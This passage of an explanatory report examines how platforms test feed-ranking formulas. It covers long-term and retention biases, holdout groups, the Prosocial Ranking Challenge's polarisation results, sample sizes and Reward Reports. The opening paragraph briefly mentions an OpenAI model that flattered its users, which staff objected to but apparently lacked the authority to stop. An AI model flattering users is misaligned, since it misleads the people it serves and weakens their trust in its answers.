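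Stopping a trial because of harm calls for a lower standard of evidence. A platform might end the trial if reports of harassment stay 10% above the control group's for two weeks, even if chance could explain the difference, because ending a good trial early usually does less damage than continuing a harmful one. Somebody must also have the authority to apply the rule. The OpenAI staff who objected to the flattering model apparently lacked that authority.

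### Why a two-week test can favour the wrong version

Microsoft executives wanted the company's search engine, Bing, to handle a larger share of all searches. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) describes how poorer search results sharply increased queries per user in the short term, because people had to search more often to find what they wanted. A short test judged by the number of queries would have favoured the worse version, although frustrated users would eventually have switched to a competitor.

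People also take time to change their habits. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from staff at several platforms, reports that the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the remaining gap keeps halving each month, only 28% of the effect is visible on day 14, 88% after three months and 98% after six.

A formula's slow effects can reverse its early gains. For example, a formula might immediately raise activity by 1% but also drive people away, causing a loss that grows towards 3% at the same monthly rate. A two-week test would show an average gain of about 0.6%, but the gain would become a loss on day 18, and activity would end up 2% lower. One platform ignores the first few days of each test because users react to novelty, but this doesn't help detect effects that take months to appear.

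*Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) explains an even slower problem, which arises when a change helps one kind of user and harms another. Suppose a platform has 1,000 casual users, of whom 40% leave each month, and 1,000 devoted users, of whom 1% leave. Each month 400 casual and 10 devoted users join, so both groups stay the same size. A new formula then cuts the casual users' departure rate to 36% but raises the devoted users' rate to 1.5%.

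| | Old formula | New formula |
|---|---|---|
| Original users still present after one month | 1,590 | **1,625** |
| Casual users in the long run | 1,000 | 1,111 |
| Devoted users in the long run | 1,000 | 667 |
| All users in the long run | **2,000** | 1,778 |

The new formula leads by 35 users after a one-month test but eventually leaves the platform 11% smaller. The total would not fall below 2,000 until the 27th month, so even a year-long trial would favour the new formula if staff looked only at the total. Counting departures separately for casual and devoted users would reveal the problem sooner. But to detect the change among devoted users reliably within a month, the platform would need about 7,700 of them in each group.

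Companies can look for slow effects by keeping a random group of users, called a holdout group, on the old version for months or years after everyone else has moved to the new one. Facebook did the reverse in its two-year test of quality terms, giving the changed formula to a random group and leaving everyone else on the usual one.

A holdout group also measures the combined effect of many launches. If 40 changes each appeared to raise a measure by 0.25%, the company might expect a total gain of about 10%. But it launched only the changes that did well in tests, so some of those gains were luck, and some changes may have had overlapping effects. The holdout group might show that the real gain was only 4%.

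This comparison has to include people who have left, or a version that drives away its unhappiest users will seem to make people happier. Holdout groups also miss the effects of changes in what authors write, as do other experiments that change only some people's feeds.

### Five alternative rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge met most of these conditions without any platform's cooperation. Stray and colleagues built a browser extension that sent the top posts in a user's Facebook, Reddit or X feed to a server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the user saw them. They randomly assigned 9,386 adults in the United States to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives. The six-month experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, spanning a presidential election. The control group's posts went through the same server with the same half-second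 delay.

*Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024) registered ten primary outcomes before any ranking changed, including affective polarisation, well-being, political knowledge and time spent on the platforms. The research team chose two of the rankings itself and three through a competition among researchers. Several of the rankings favour bridging content.

In the table, effects on polarisation and experience are in standard deviations (SD), and bold marks results that are significant at the 5% level.

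| Ranking | What it did | Affective polarisation | Reported experience | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults, threats and moral outrage | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **+0.48** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **+0.36** |
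| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | **−0.51** |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | +0.19 |
| All five together | | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | **+0.32** |

Affective polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations on average. On a 100-point scale, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees, compared with an average gap of about 40. The gap in the United States has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades, so the change equals about two and a half years of that growth. Well-being, empathy for opponents and support for partisan violence did not change detectably. News knowledge did not either, even among people whose feeds contained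 extra news.

The statistical evidence for the fall in polarisation is fairly weak. If the rankings had no effect, a change this large in the polarisation index would still occur about 2% of the time, and a 1.5-degree change in the gap about 6% of the time. A strict correction for testing ten outcomes would require a probability below 0.5%. A less strict threshold is arguably justified for polarisation because most of the rankings were meant to reduce it. The evidence that users' experience worsened is stronger, with a corresponding probability of about 0.2%.

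The researchers measured experience by asking whether people had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been affected negatively or seen something bad for the world. The decline came mainly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both inserted posts from accounts users had not chosen to follow. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that more news about opponents may be "kind of a downer", and adds that the team had no proper cycle of user testing. A platform could probably fix some of this, but should not assume that a less polarising feed will be more pleasant.

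People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X, where the average was about three minutes. Stray and colleagues conclude that better rankings need not conflict with a platform's business. However, total time on all three platforms, the main measure in the registered plan, fell by only 0.19 minutes a day, which was not significant at the 5% level.

The time figures also need checking, because those for all five rankings are almost identical to those for the two Uprank Bridging rankings alone, and Stray and colleagues do not explain why. A plain average of the five separate results gives smaller changes in the same directions: 0.29 fewer minutes on Facebook, 0.12 fewer on Reddit and 0.13 more on X.

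The team planned from the start to pool the five rankings. Pooling makes a small effect easier to detect, but it shows only that changes of this kind can reduce polarisation on average, not which one a platform should adopt. Add News had the largest measured effect, but the differences between it and the other rankings were too uncertain to separate them reliably. Its true effect is probably closer to the average, just as a school with the biggest one-year gain in test scores has usually had some luck.

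Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and only 3,739 answered the final survey in January 2025. The rankings cannot have caused the earliest drop-outs, because everyone had an ordinary feed for the first two weeks. Later drop-out was similar across the groups, which is reassuring, but the results still describe people who were willing to keep such an extension. By the final survey, participants had used the new rankings for only three to four months, so the polarisation result does not cover the full six months.

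The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Participants therefore still saw a good deal of the platforms' ordinary ranking, which probably reduced the measured effects. This is one reason the team expects larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranking. Another is that less polarised people tend to share less polarising posts, which would then affect their friends. Politicians and journalists might also write more constructively if the ranking rewarded it.

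Those incentives could also weaken the effect. Nobody in the experiment was writing posts to score well in the new rankings, but on a real platform many authors would. The team dropped its measure of nuance from the two Uprank Bridging rankings because it mostly picked out long comments. If a platform had launched with that measure, people could have raised their scores by padding their comments.

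The funding is another reason to repeat the experiment. Google Jigsaw, a Google unit that makes software for detecting toxic comments, was one of several funders and helped pay for the two rankings that used its software. The paper's authors, who included Jigsaw staff, declared no competing interests. Preregistration limits how far a funder can influence the results, but the choice of which rankings to test came before registration.

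### What two shorter experiments add

Piccardi and colleagues tested a narrower change on X in the summer of 2024, with 1,256 people who saw some political content. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and marked any post that expressed at least four. Participants used their ordinary feeds for three days, and then for a week the researchers changed how many marked posts some of them saw.

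| | Fewer marked posts | More marked posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure | −91% | +23% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party, in degrees | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Each interval only just excludes zero, but the two results support each other because opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects. People also felt less angry and sad while reading feeds with fewer marked posts, and angrier and sadder while reading feeds with more. These differences had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. Time on X, reposts and likes did not change significantly, though the trial could have missed small effects. It also cannot show how long the change in warmth lasted, because the final survey was the day after the experiment ended.

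Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with this experiment's 2.1, but Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards opponents, while the Challenge measured the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. About half of the narrowing in the Challenge came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which not everyone would count as an improvement.

In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024) tested feeds that they controlled completely. They had 497 Americans vote for, vote against or pass on 72 short arguments about six topics. Another 1,000 people rated their beliefs on each topic from 0 to 100, read three of the arguments, and rated their beliefs again. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The other three were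 forecasts that could soon be checked, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record.

Each participant saw one of five kinds of feed, which selected arguments in different ways:

- at random
- by the total number of votes for or against
- by approval from people with the reader's own politics, a simple form of personalised engagement ranking
- by how evenly approval was split between liberals and conservatives, a form of bridging
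- by approval from the other side and indifference on the reader's own, which the researchers call intelligence-based ranking

Participants liked the arguments in the personalised engagement feed, but their beliefs became more polarised and less accurate than with any other feed. Bridging brought opinions closer together on some topics, and intelligence-based ranking improved some forecasts. The 2024 paper and its later version, *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2026), both report partial support for these alternatives. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) adds that the effects varied greatly by topic and that neither alternative was always better.

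This supports judging a feed by something other than how much users like it. It is weak evidence about real platforms, where people read far more than three posts and may forget them within a week. Only about 200 people saw each kind of feed. To estimate changes in collective belief, the researchers drew 10,000 groups of 100 from each set, and they rightly didn't treat these groups as independent evidence because the groups overlapped. Their bridging rule also ignored how much approval an argument received, so an argument with five votes from each side would rank above one with 100 from one side and 90 from the other.

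### How many people a trial needs

Effects as small as the Challenge's are hard to tell apart from chance. To detect a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups, a simple trial needs about this many people in each:

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}\approx\frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. To detect an effect of 0.03, the trial needs about 17,400 people per group, or nearly 35,000 in total. Detecting an effect half that size would take four times as many people.

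Measuring people before the trial reduces this number. Someone who detested the other party in August will probably still detest it in January, whatever their feed contains, so researchers can use the earlier answers to remove much of the variation between people. If the correlation between people's earlier and later answers is $\rho$, this adjustment multiplies the required number by $1-\rho^2$.

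| Correlation between earlier and later answers | People per group to detect 0.03 SD | Smallest effect detectable with 2,500 per group |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier measurement | 17,400 | 0.079 SD |
| 0.5 | 13,100 | 0.069 SD |
| 0.8 | 6,300 | 0.048 SD |
| 0.9 | 3,300 | 0.035 SD |

The Challenge relied on such measurements. Its published margins of error imply 80% power to detect an effect of about 0.034 SD in the pooled comparison and about 0.05 SD in the comparison for each ranking. All five measured effects were smaller than 0.05 SD, so the three rankings without significant results may also work.

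Drop-out adds to the cost. Recruitment for the Challenge cost over \$400,000, or more than \$100 for each person who answered the final survey. At that price, a trial that needed 6,300 such people in each of two groups would cost about \$1.3 million. A platform can recruit its own users much more cheaply, but a small platform may not have enough users.

With 5,000 users and a correlation of 0.8, for example, a platform could not reliably detect an effect as small as the Challenge's. If it found no significant difference, it should report the range of effects consistent with its data rather than claim that the new feed does no harm. It could also test a larger change to the feed, or ask narrower questions about experiences that the feed directly affects. Several small platforms could run the same trial and combine their results. Members of the Challenge team are building GreenEarth, open-source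 ranking software for Bluesky and related apps, which might make shared trials easier.

### Watching the objective after launch

A successful trial shows how the new objective performed before authors and staff had adapted to it. The platform should therefore keep measuring some outcomes that it doesn't use in the ranking formula or in deciding which changes to launch. It might survey a random sample of users every three months, including people who have stopped using the feed. If predicted answers to "worth your time" keep rising while more people say they regret their visits, the proxy is probably failing. The survey will stay useful only if managers don't start rewarding staff for improving its results.

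Complaints can reveal harms that nobody thought to include in a survey, and a complaint form can be open to people who don't use the platform. But the number of complaints is a poor measure of harm. It can fall because the form is hard to find or because people no longer expect an answer, and those who gain from a mistake rarely report it. Staff learn more by reading a random sample of complaints and looking for new kinds of problem.

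Outside auditors can check whether a company has chosen measures that make it look good. Researchers can do this without the company's permission by using browser extensions, but only on computers and at considerable cost. A company that already has a holdout group could give auditors access to the anonymised results, which they could use to answer many of the same questions for more users, including those on phones.

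Auditors also need to know what the company was trying to achieve, and Reward Reports are a proposed way to document this. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) argues that designers should write them before launch, so that the people affected can discuss what the system will optimise. According to *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023), designers continue to assess the system after launch. The template in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers who owns the system, how long the objective will be in use, and why optimisation is better than a fixed rule.

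A platform could keep a record along these lines for the feed that predicts whether posts are worth people's time:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Owner and dates | Ranking team, from 1 March, with a review on 1 June |
| Goal | People are glad a month later that they used the feed |
| Objective | Predicted "worth your time" answers, plus twice the predicted chance of a comment |
| Alternative considered | Newest first, rejected because frequent posters would fill the feed |
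| Expected failure | Long posts score well whether or not they are useful |
| Outside check | Quarterly survey about regret, and a holdout group of 2% of users |
| Authority to stop | Head of safety, without needing the ranking team's agreement |
| Change on 12 April | Weight on comments halved because angry arguments had increased |

X's published code shows that the company raised the weight of a like in late 2026, but not what it expected this to achieve, so outsiders cannot judge whether the change worked. A Reward Report would record the expectation before the result was known. Companies could still write vague reports or leave out commercial motives, as Facebook did when it publicly explained "meaningful social interactions" without mentioning its worry about falling activity. An auditor would therefore have to compare the report with the code, the test results and the company's internal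 discussions.
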